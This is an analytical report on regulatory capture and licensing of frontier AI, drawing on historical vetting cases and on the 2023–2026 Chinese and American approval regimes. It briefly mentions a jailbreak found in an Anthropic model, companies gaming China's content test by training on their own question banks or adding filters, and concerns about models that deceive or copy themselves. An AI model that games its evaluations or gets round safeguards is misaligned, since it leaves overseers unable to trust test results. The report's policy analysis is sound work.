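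This comes closer to capture than the Boeing case, because the commission described what the public interest required, how the regulators had failed to serve it and what the industry had done to cause that failure. It was mostly corrosive capture. The commission found that the regulators had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, so they were reluctant to make rules that suggested otherwise. They also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, Japan replaced them with a new authority attached to the environment ministry.

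The FRONTIER Act gives its main powers to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. A commerce secretary may find it hard to stop the release of a product he is also promoting abroad, though that doesn't make the department unfit to oversee AI.

### What experts fear in AI policy

There is little direct evidence of capture in AI regulation, partly because little AI regulation exists. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might influence American rules. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some aims over others. These concerns are closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory.

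Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10 and control of information in 9. The high status of people in the industry, which can make officials defer to them, came up in 7.

These figures show which kinds of influence a small group of informed people thought of. They don't show how often each kind occurs or whether any has changed a policy, so they would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Experts may also notice public campaigns more easily than private conversations.

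### What OpenAI proposed for its own regulation

AI developers now publish their own plans for how the government should regulate them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's June 2026 plan line by line. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release.

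Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release anyway. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Developers would still have to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, which might embarrass a company into fixing a serious problem. But this would do little to deter a company that cared more about being first.

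The developers would also help design the tests. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model, so the plan would have CAISI develop one with the companies, using measurements they supply. Khan considers this the companies' most lasting source of influence in the plan, because even if the law is neutral, whoever designs the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that companies must have some input, since they employ most of the experts, and recommends that CAISI keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders check them.

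Developers would hire the outside auditors, as plants did in Gujarat. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public report was complete or its deletions were justified. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone else choose them. She adds that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be quicker than creating an industry of private auditors. CAISI would still have to recruit from those developers, and the plan has no rules on conflicts of interest.

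None of this proves that OpenAI was trying to capture its regulator. The plan would impose new federal duties and give CAISI more money, staff and authority, and OpenAI published it for anyone to criticise. Opposing an agency veto is a respectable position, and many people who don't work for AI companies hold it. Even so, a legislature short of time might adopt a developer's finished plan without noticing which parts favour the developer.

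The companies don't all want the same rules. Eight days later Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which, according to Khan, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Lawmakers can use one developer's plan to find weaknesses in another's, but this helps less when all the developers want the same thing.

### Whether licences would protect the leading companies

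Critics of licensing often argue that it would shield today's leading developers from competition. Safety rules can do this even when they benefit the public overall. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies can bear the cost of FDA trials more easily than small ones, and that the 2010 American banking reforms drove many small banks out of business.

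Suppose getting a licence costs $20 million. That is 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. Most proposals therefore exempt smaller developers, but a start-up would still have to pay once its models became powerful enough. Khan compares this to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. The cost may matter little to a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, but a long delay might matter more, because its investors could lose patience.

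There is some reason to doubt that large AI companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules of that kind. It gives more weight to the risk that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom may lose work to AI, could press a regulator to restrict it in the name of safety. Stigler's own data also include a case in which political influence helped small firms. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

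The objection is strong enough to affect the design of a licence. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, pay for small applicants' tests and publish its decision times for new and established firms. Carpenter's model suggests that a gap between the two would appear even if officials were completely fair, so the authority would have to work to reduce it.

### Political use of a licence

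A government could also use licences to reward its friends and punish its critics. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release needs permission. As an example, he says the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Under licensing, developers would compete partly on how well they got on with officials.

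This could also make applicants less honest. A developer that reports a weakness in its model needs to trust that the authority will treat the weakness as a safety problem. If it expects officials to use the report against it in a dispute over a military contract, it will probably write less down. Foreign governments, customers and competitors might also doubt whether the authority really refused a license for safety reasons.

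Some of this danger exists without a licensing law. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, describes the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, and a request that OpenAI hold one back, as de facto licensing. A statute with published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal might leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. But it would also give them a power they could use routinely over every large developer, and courts often defer to a government that cites national security.

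Protecting applicants from political pressure can also make capture easier. A developer that controls the evidence has an advantage if the authority must justify every refusal with detailed technical evidence, but if officials can refuse on suspicion, a president can tell them which developers to suspect. For rules that change often, Khan proposes public consultation and a stated reason for each change, which would at least let outsiders see who had asked for it.

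### The alternative is developers checking themselves

Supporters of licensing can reply that without it, AI developers mostly check themselves. ARI says that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way round them, and that no outside standard prevented this. Self-checking is even less independent than the arrangement in Gujarat, where the plant paid a separate auditor.

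The reply is persuasive against the view that capture is a reason to do nothing, because a weakly captured authority may still be better than none. American air travel was much safer in the 2010s than a generation earlier, although the FAA depended on manufacturers throughout. An official who sees only most of the evidence may still catch some problems that a company with a product to sell would ignore.

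An authority can also do harm by falsely reassuring people. Japan's regulators helped convince the public that nuclear plants were safe, which made it harder to argue for better protection. A federal AI licence could have a similar effect if customers and investors took it as proof that a model was safe. It might also replace stricter rules. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before CAISI has working tests, neither system will be in force.

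The reply also leaves out options between a licence and self-regulation. Castro would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with the companies, but no power to stop them. Developers would have less reason to pressure an evaluator that couldn't refuse them a licence, but also less reason to act on its findings. If the evaluator can refuse a licence, its findings matter more, so it is more important that developers don't choose or pay it.

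## Stronger vetting: how authorities found what was hidden

An evaluator that no developer chose or paid may still miss a danger if it sees only what the developer hands over. To find hidden facts, authorities have inspected records, offered amnesties, looked for things nobody had declared and listened to informants. A licensing law can give officials the power to do this, but they often start only after a scandal. Europe began road tests after outsiders had shown how much diesel cars polluted outside the laboratory, and Nevada began licensing casinos' key employees after owner licensing had failed to keep gangsters out.

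### Industrial Bio-Test's invented data

In the early 1970s, American companies already had to submit animal safety studies to get new drugs and pesticides approved. RQA's *Development in the 1970s*, part of a training course by a professional association for research quality, says authorities largely accepted these studies without question until the mid-1970s.

Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, put the output of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, at about 22,000 studies, or 35 to 40 per cent of all tests by private American laboratories.

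In a typical long-term study, a laboratory feeds a chemical to rats for two years, weighs them regularly and examines their organs for tumours. Philip Smith, an assistant at IBT, later testified that staff had not recorded some of the rats' weights in its studies of PCBs, industrial chemicals that Monsanto sold. He said he watched his supervisor, Paul Wright, make up numbers to fill the gaps. Staff also replaced dead rats with live ones without saying so, and left some bodies to rot until nobody could examine the tissue.

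Rosner and Markowitz, who have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, use the company's internal documents to argue that it shared the blame. When a draft report in 1975 called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. Wright had worked for Monsanto before he joined IBT, and he returned to Monsanto in 1972. Government inspectors later found evidence that Monsanto had known of serious problems with two studies of other chemicals before it submitted the reports.

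In 1976, the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to look at the others. Licensing deserves some credit, because companies had sent the FDA such studies to get their products approved. But by then IBT had been producing them for more than 20 years. The FDA and the EPA began inspecting private laboratories only in 1977, according to GAO's *Delays and Unresolved Issues Plague New Pesticide Protection Programs*, a report by Congress's audit office. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* recounts that a wider FDA survey then found similar problems at other laboratories.

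Repairing the damage took years. Hoffman reports in *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* that IBT had tested about 200 pesticide ingredients besides the two that led to charges over false data. EPA (1983) said many of the pesticides it had registered based on IBT's data later needed lengthy retesting. It also reported that a court had found three former IBT officials guilty that October, although Rosner and Markowitz date the convictions to August.

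The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice rules took effect in June 1979, and the EPA adopted similar ones in 1983. A laboratory must write the plan for a study in advance and put one scientist in charge of the study. Staff must sign and date the raw data, and anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible. A separate quality-assurance unit inspects the work. The laboratory must keep its records and specimens so that an inspector can trace a figure in the final report back to an individual animal.

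These rules make it harder to invent a result, but they don't ensure that the laboratory ran the right test. A study can follow all of them and still use too few animals to detect a harm. An AI authority could require similar records linking each reported score to the exact model file and the model's answers. Computers record most of this automatically, but a developer can delete the records or rerun the test in minutes, so someone outside the testing team would need to keep a copy.

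### An amnesty at $6,000 a study

Unlike drugs and pesticides, most industrial chemicals did not need approval. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but not to test it first. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that the EPA usually had few if any test results for new chemicals, and had reviewed only about 2 per cent of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began.

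The EPA therefore relied heavily on section 8(e) of the Act, which requires a company to tell the agency immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. By 1991 the EPA believed that some companies were explaining away alarming studies instead of reporting them. Companies replied that the fines discouraged them from searching their files for old studies.

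The EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out a one-time amnesty. A company that joined had to search its files and hand over whatever it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company would therefore reach the cap after about 167 animal studies and pay nothing for any more. A senior official had to certify that the final report was complete, and the normal penalties still applied to anything left out. The EPA warned that it would pursue companies that did not join.

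About 125 companies had signed up and submitted thousands of studies by October 1992, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). That is a lot for about 18 months, since the EPA's *Basic Information* counts about 16,500 submissions under section 8(e) in total from 1977 to September 2006. Not every late study had been deliberately hidden, since the guide says the EPA and the industry had understood the duty differently. The total also doesn't show how many studies revealed a significant danger.

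### Why a discount for confession can work

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) explain in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* why a lower penalty for people who confess need not encourage offences. Suppose the authority has a 10 per cent chance of catching a company that hides a study, and would fine it $1 million. Hiding the study costs the company $100,000 on average, so it will confess if it can pay slightly less than that. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose almost as much as before, so the rule deters it nearly as well. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess.

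The EPA charged much less than the maximum fine, which was then $25,000 a day. Hiding one study for a year could in theory cost a company $9.1 million, so confessing for $6,000 was cheaper if the company thought its chance of getting caught was above about 1 in 1,500. But no judge had ever imposed the full daily fine under section 8(e). Under the formula the EPA later used for less serious cases, the fine would be about $304,000 a year, and confessing would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught was above 2 per cent.

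The calculation works only if the fine is the main thing a company fears. DuPont joined the amnesty and settled under it in 1996, but it did not hand over 1981 data on PFOA, a chemical it used in making Teflon. The data came from pregnant workers and their babies, and gave the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. The EPA first saw the data in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over polluted drinking water, sent the agency a copy. DuPont maintained that the data only confirmed animal findings it had already reported.

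According to the EPA's memorandum on the case, the theoretical maximum fine for withholding the 1981 data was about $184 million. In 2005 DuPont settled this and seven other allegations for $10.25 million, the EPA's largest civil administrative penalty up to then, and some environmental projects. The amnesty had weakened part of the government's case because the EPA had amended its terms so often that a judge could not tell whether the agency had given up its right to punish DuPont for failing to report the polluted water.

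EWG, the campaign group whose petition led to the case, estimated that Teflon products earned DuPont $200 million a year. If DuPont had reported the data in 1981, it might have faced restrictions and lawsuits much sooner, and an amnesty from fines would not have protected it from either. Similarly, an AI developer that reported a dangerous test result could escape a fine but still lose permission to release the model.

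### What Iraq had not declared

Companies in the amnesty had a list of their own studies to search, but inspectors who suspect an undeclared project may have no such list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had this problem in Iraq, which had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared, compared it with the records and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA could in principle ask to inspect an undeclared site, but it had never used this power to look for a secret programme.

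Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much wider access, and they had help from intelligence agencies and a defector. In June that year they photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days because they refused to give the papers back.

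The IAEA soon applied what it had learned. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, which it could not force North Korea to open, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a country can add to its existing inspection arrangements. A country that does so must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. They use this information to judge whether the country's declarations are complete as well as accurate.

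More than 140 countries now have such an agreement in force, but it is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline it. Iran had none in 2002, when an exile group revealed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It is also hard to say how many secret programmes the protocol has prevented, because a government that drops a plan for fear of discovery is unlikely to announce it.

An AI authority could make the same change by comparing a developer's declared models with the computers it owns or rents. Suppose its chips could perform 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, and its declared training, research and customer service account for 2 × 10^26. Officials could ask about the remaining 10^26. The developer might say that the chips stood idle or broke down, so officials would want to check electricity bills and the data centre's logs. Undeclared training would be easier to disguise than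 uranium enrichment, since the same chips also answer customers' questions and a deleted model leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

### Who reveals fraud

Several of these cases involved informants, including Ranbaxy's former manager and the Volkswagen employee who disobeyed his superiors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to measure how much such people matter. They traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

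No single group dominated. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the fraud cases, and journalists and regulators outside the financial markets revealed 13 per cent each. Auditors revealed 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of listed companies, revealed only 7 per cent. People whose job was to find fraud found less of it than people who came across it in other work.

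In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that employee claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to speak up. Under American law, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, normally 15 to 30 per cent. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in industries where such rewards were not available.

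The comparison suggests that protection from dismissal is not enough by itself, though rewards may not explain the whole difference, because health-care fraud may be easier for staff to recognise. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer that could be worth millions of dollars, and a disclosure that stopped a release would make those shares less valuable. A reward based on a percentage of the fine would be generous only if the fine were large, and the FRONTIER Act's fine for a false disclosure statement is not large.

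### Frauds that nobody found

All these cases are known because the concealment failed, so they can make authorities look better at finding lies than they are. They can also exaggerate the value of informants if frauds with many witnesses are more likely to be exposed.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron turned out to be a fraud. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at the old accounts, as did investors and journalists. The paper compares the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at similar companies that had used other auditors.

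Suppose closer scrutiny reveals fraud at six in every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny reveals it at two in every 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds. The share is even smaller if closer scrutiny also missed some frauds among the former Andersen clients.

A third is close to the researchers' own estimate. They conclude that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 per cent. The 10 per cent figure would be too high if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients. The researchers looked for signs of this and found little, but could not rule it out.

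An AI authority that caught liars at the same rate, one in three, and imposed the $1 billion fine from the earlier example would deter lying if it gave honest applicants a conditional licence. If it refused them a licence, that rate would be far too low. This is only a rough guide, because frauds against investors may be easier or harder to find than lies on a licence application.

An authority can measure what auditors miss before one of them collapses. In Gujarat, repeat measurements showed how many breaches the plants' own auditors had failed to report. There are too few frontier developers for a random sample of companies to reveal much, but officials could choose test results, incident logs or training runs at random and check each one thoroughly. Comparing their findings with the developer's reports would help them estimate how much went unreported, at least in the records the developer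 had kept.

### The cost of checking thoroughly

Strict vetting can also hurt people by keeping useful products from them. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) studied the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove that their products worked. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law, but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law and found little sign that it had kept ineffective drugs off the market. He likened its net cost to consumers to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescription drugs. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new medicines reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

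Critics replied that other countries had seen a decline too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had less demanding rules. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so the law probably explains only part of the decline. Peltzman may also have underestimated the law's benefits. The law led the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

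A shortage of staff caused some of the delay. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and reviews became much faster even though companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. But the law also set deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. This is a reason for caution about giving an AI authority a fixed time to decide, especially if, as under OpenAI's plan, the developer may release the model when the time runs out.

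Officials may be too slow even when they have enough staff, because the victims of a bad drug are visible, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it existed. Patients would also rarely know about a delayed model that could have helped to find a treatment. The authority can inspect records, make random checks and reward informants after it grants a licence, which causes less delay than another round of tests beforehand. But these measures would be too late for a model that could do irreversible harm in its first week.

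### What AI companies have agreed to

The most ambitious promise so far is to embed outside evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei proposed this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could see how staff use an unreleased model, which someone testing the public version cannot.

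These commitments are voluntary, so the companies can set the terms and later change them. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access to records and staff, but it has not passed. Outsiders have had some access after an accident. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation of how OpenAI's models had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

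Evaluators who stay at one company for years may become reluctant to challenge it. American regulators have long kept examiners in the offices of the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. An AI authority could move evaluators between companies every year or two, though each evaluator would need time to learn how the new company worked.

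Protection for informants has gone further, and some of it is already law. Since January 2026, California has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let those employees report problems anonymously inside the company. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who came across a hidden project might not qualify. It also offers no reward. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover staff across the country and give those wrongly dismissed the right to return to their jobs and receive double their lost pay.

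Public pressure has changed company practice too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

Searching for undeclared training is still mostly a proposal. ControlAI's licences for data centres would give officials some of the records they needed, and Nvidia's checks on the location of chips could help them find undeclared data centres. Lawmakers seem to have given even less attention to an amnesty, although it would require few resources. When a licensing law took effect, developers could have a few months to report, at a reduced penalty, old incidents and test results that state laws had already required them to disclose. Few would accept unless they also knew what the authority would then do to their licences.

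## What the first AI approval regimes have shown

AI developers already have some experience of how governments use the facts developers disclose. China has screened public AI services before launch since August 2023. In 2026 the American government began to influence when some models could go on sale, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved in China

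China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first complete a security assessment.

*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) describes two routes to approval. A company that runs a model it has developed or adapted must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company that only connects its app to an already filed model can register with a local office instead. Registration normally avoids a full review of the model's original training and data, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026).

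Although it is called a filing, the procedure works much like a licence in practice, because a service that needs a filing cannot lawfully open to the public without one. The company sends the local office a report on its own security assessment, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. It also gives officials accounts so that they can try the service.

### The Chinese test

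In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical standards for the general duties in the Measures. Its rules list 31 risks, from threats to national unity and "core socialist values" to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company must write a bank of questions covering all of them, and assessors draw a random sample from it. A second bank contains questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a third contains questions that it should not refuse.

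| What the test checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model tested on 300 questions from each of the last two banks must therefore refuse at least 285 from the first and at most 15 from the second. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The second bank's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking all such subjects. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 takes broadly the same approach.

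This test's weakness is that the applicant writes the questions. A company could fill the question banks with easy questions, or train its model on them, and truthfully report that it passed. Officials reduce the problem by asking their own questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company who said that the company had failed its first attempt and that the reason was unclear. The company consulted others in the industry, made changes and passed on its second attempt, after several months.

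This is about the closest thing to a documented case of teaching to the test, and it also shows a drawback of preventing it. Companies can prepare because the pass marks are public, but the officials' own questions are secret, so a company that fails may have to guess what to fix. Some of its changes may raise its score without improving the service.

Companies can also pass by adding a filter instead of changing the model. In January 2025 users of the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, watched it write answers to political questions and then delete them. People who downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere didn't encounter that filter, although the model itself still avoided some subjects. The rules apply to the service, so the filter doesn't break them. Officials can therefore learn from a pass what the public will see, but not what the model can do.

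Evasion is better documented among services that skip the procedure altogether. In the spring of 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against AI products that lacked a filing or broke other rules. By June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 products, but it did not say how many lacked a filing. There is little public evidence of companies cheating in the test itself, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing, because officials don't publish the test results or explain individual refusals.

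### How many services, and what officials learn about them

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered by 31 October 2026. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies, as ABC Color points out in *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

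Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than filing. Sabio gives 988 filings and 598 registrations at the end of June, so filings rose by 26 per cent in four months and registrations by 60 per cent. Most of these companies probably registered because building on somebody else's model is cheaper, but the lighter review is another reason to build that way. The regulator also completed 133 filings in September and October, or more than two a day, which is fast if each involves a thorough examination.

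The approvals do not seem to have held back use of generative AI in China, which had more than 700 million users at the end of June, according to ABC Color. However, the public learns little from the procedure. A service must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so customers can confirm that it went through the system but can't tell how well it did.

The Chinese rules mainly screen content. Under the 2024 document, companies should be careful about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these. Sabio adds that the filing rules generally don't cover internal research or systems used only by a company's own staff. A developer could therefore build a very capable model for its own use, or for a client it preferred not to name, without having to explain its aims to the CAC under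 these rules.

China's experience suggests that a government can screen many AI services before launch. It is weak evidence about whether developers will admit to dangers, because the test rarely covers those that worry most supporters of licensing.

### The American order that disclaimed a licence

A model's abilities, rather than what it might say in public, prompted the American controls. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to show officials powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

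The order also said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that despite this passage the government had built the equivalent of a licensing system within weeks.

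On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the controls to a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) that an Amazon researcher found in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive told officials that the jailbreak might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

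Export controls usually cover goods or technical information that leave the country, but they can also treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone, which it said was necessary to comply, and this in effect took two products off the American market.

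Reddie considers the legal basis unsettled. The models stayed on computers in the United States, and customers abroad received only the models' answers. It is unclear whether the export laws give the government power over that kind of access.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American companies and agencies, around 100 according to Engadget, use Mythos 5 again. It told Anthropic by letter that "a license will no longer be required" for them, so at least one government department was by then openly talking about licences. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, and customers began to regain access the next day.

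### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day the Commerce Department eased controls on Mythos 5. It had planned a wide release but gave the model only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and that the government had asked for the limited release. It had also told the government who the partners were. Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

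No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had taken a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed. The inference is reasonable, though nobody at the company appears to have confirmed it. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer, or shared some of the officials' concerns.

The episode fits the definition of de facto licensing fairly well, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials approved it. But it lacked most of what makes a licence predictable. There was no published standard or deadline, and OpenAI would have had no obvious way to appeal a refusal.

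The government finished a framework for these reviews in time for a 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Officials did invite AI companies to read it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). A few days earlier, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews were really voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

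Secret test questions are harder to game, but that doesn't justify secrecy about who must submit a model or what happens if it fails. Only companies that have read the framework can prepare for it, which puts start-ups that haven't at a disadvantage, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have treated two similar models alike.

### The testers who stopped publishing

Until June, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published some of its findings from testing AI models before release. Shortly after the June order, officials told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to test models internally.

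OpenAI, whose June plan would have strengthened CAISI, talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. This is some evidence that developers do not always want weaker scrutiny. The company may have preferred a civilian tester it knew over the security agencies, which could be slower and less open.

The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

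That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had tested leading models before their release for several years, by agreement with the developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

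Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request apparently also covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the request's importance.

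The administration reversed the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute then received the models it had missed.

The order in which testers see a model matters if they find different things. Suppose American and British testers, working independently, would each find half of a model's serious weaknesses, and so three-quarters between them. If the British had to wait until after release, the model would reach the public with half of its serious weaknesses undiscovered instead of a quarter. The actual difference would be smaller if both teams used similar methods, and larger if the better-funded British team usually found more.

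### Did the government learn more while the public learned less?

These events arguably gave the government more information and the public less. Officials saw GPT-5.6 before its launch and learned who would use it first. They also got a promise from Anthropic to search for security risks. Over the same months, CAISI's reports stopped, the framework stayed secret, and a foreign tester that had been publishing results lost some of its access for a few weeks.

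The second half of this reading is stronger. The public has lost a regular official source of information, and nothing has replaced it. Much of what outsiders know about the GPT-5.6 review comes from OpenAI, which chose to explain why its launch was limited. If the company had called the limited release a technical precaution, customers might never have learned that the government had asked for it.

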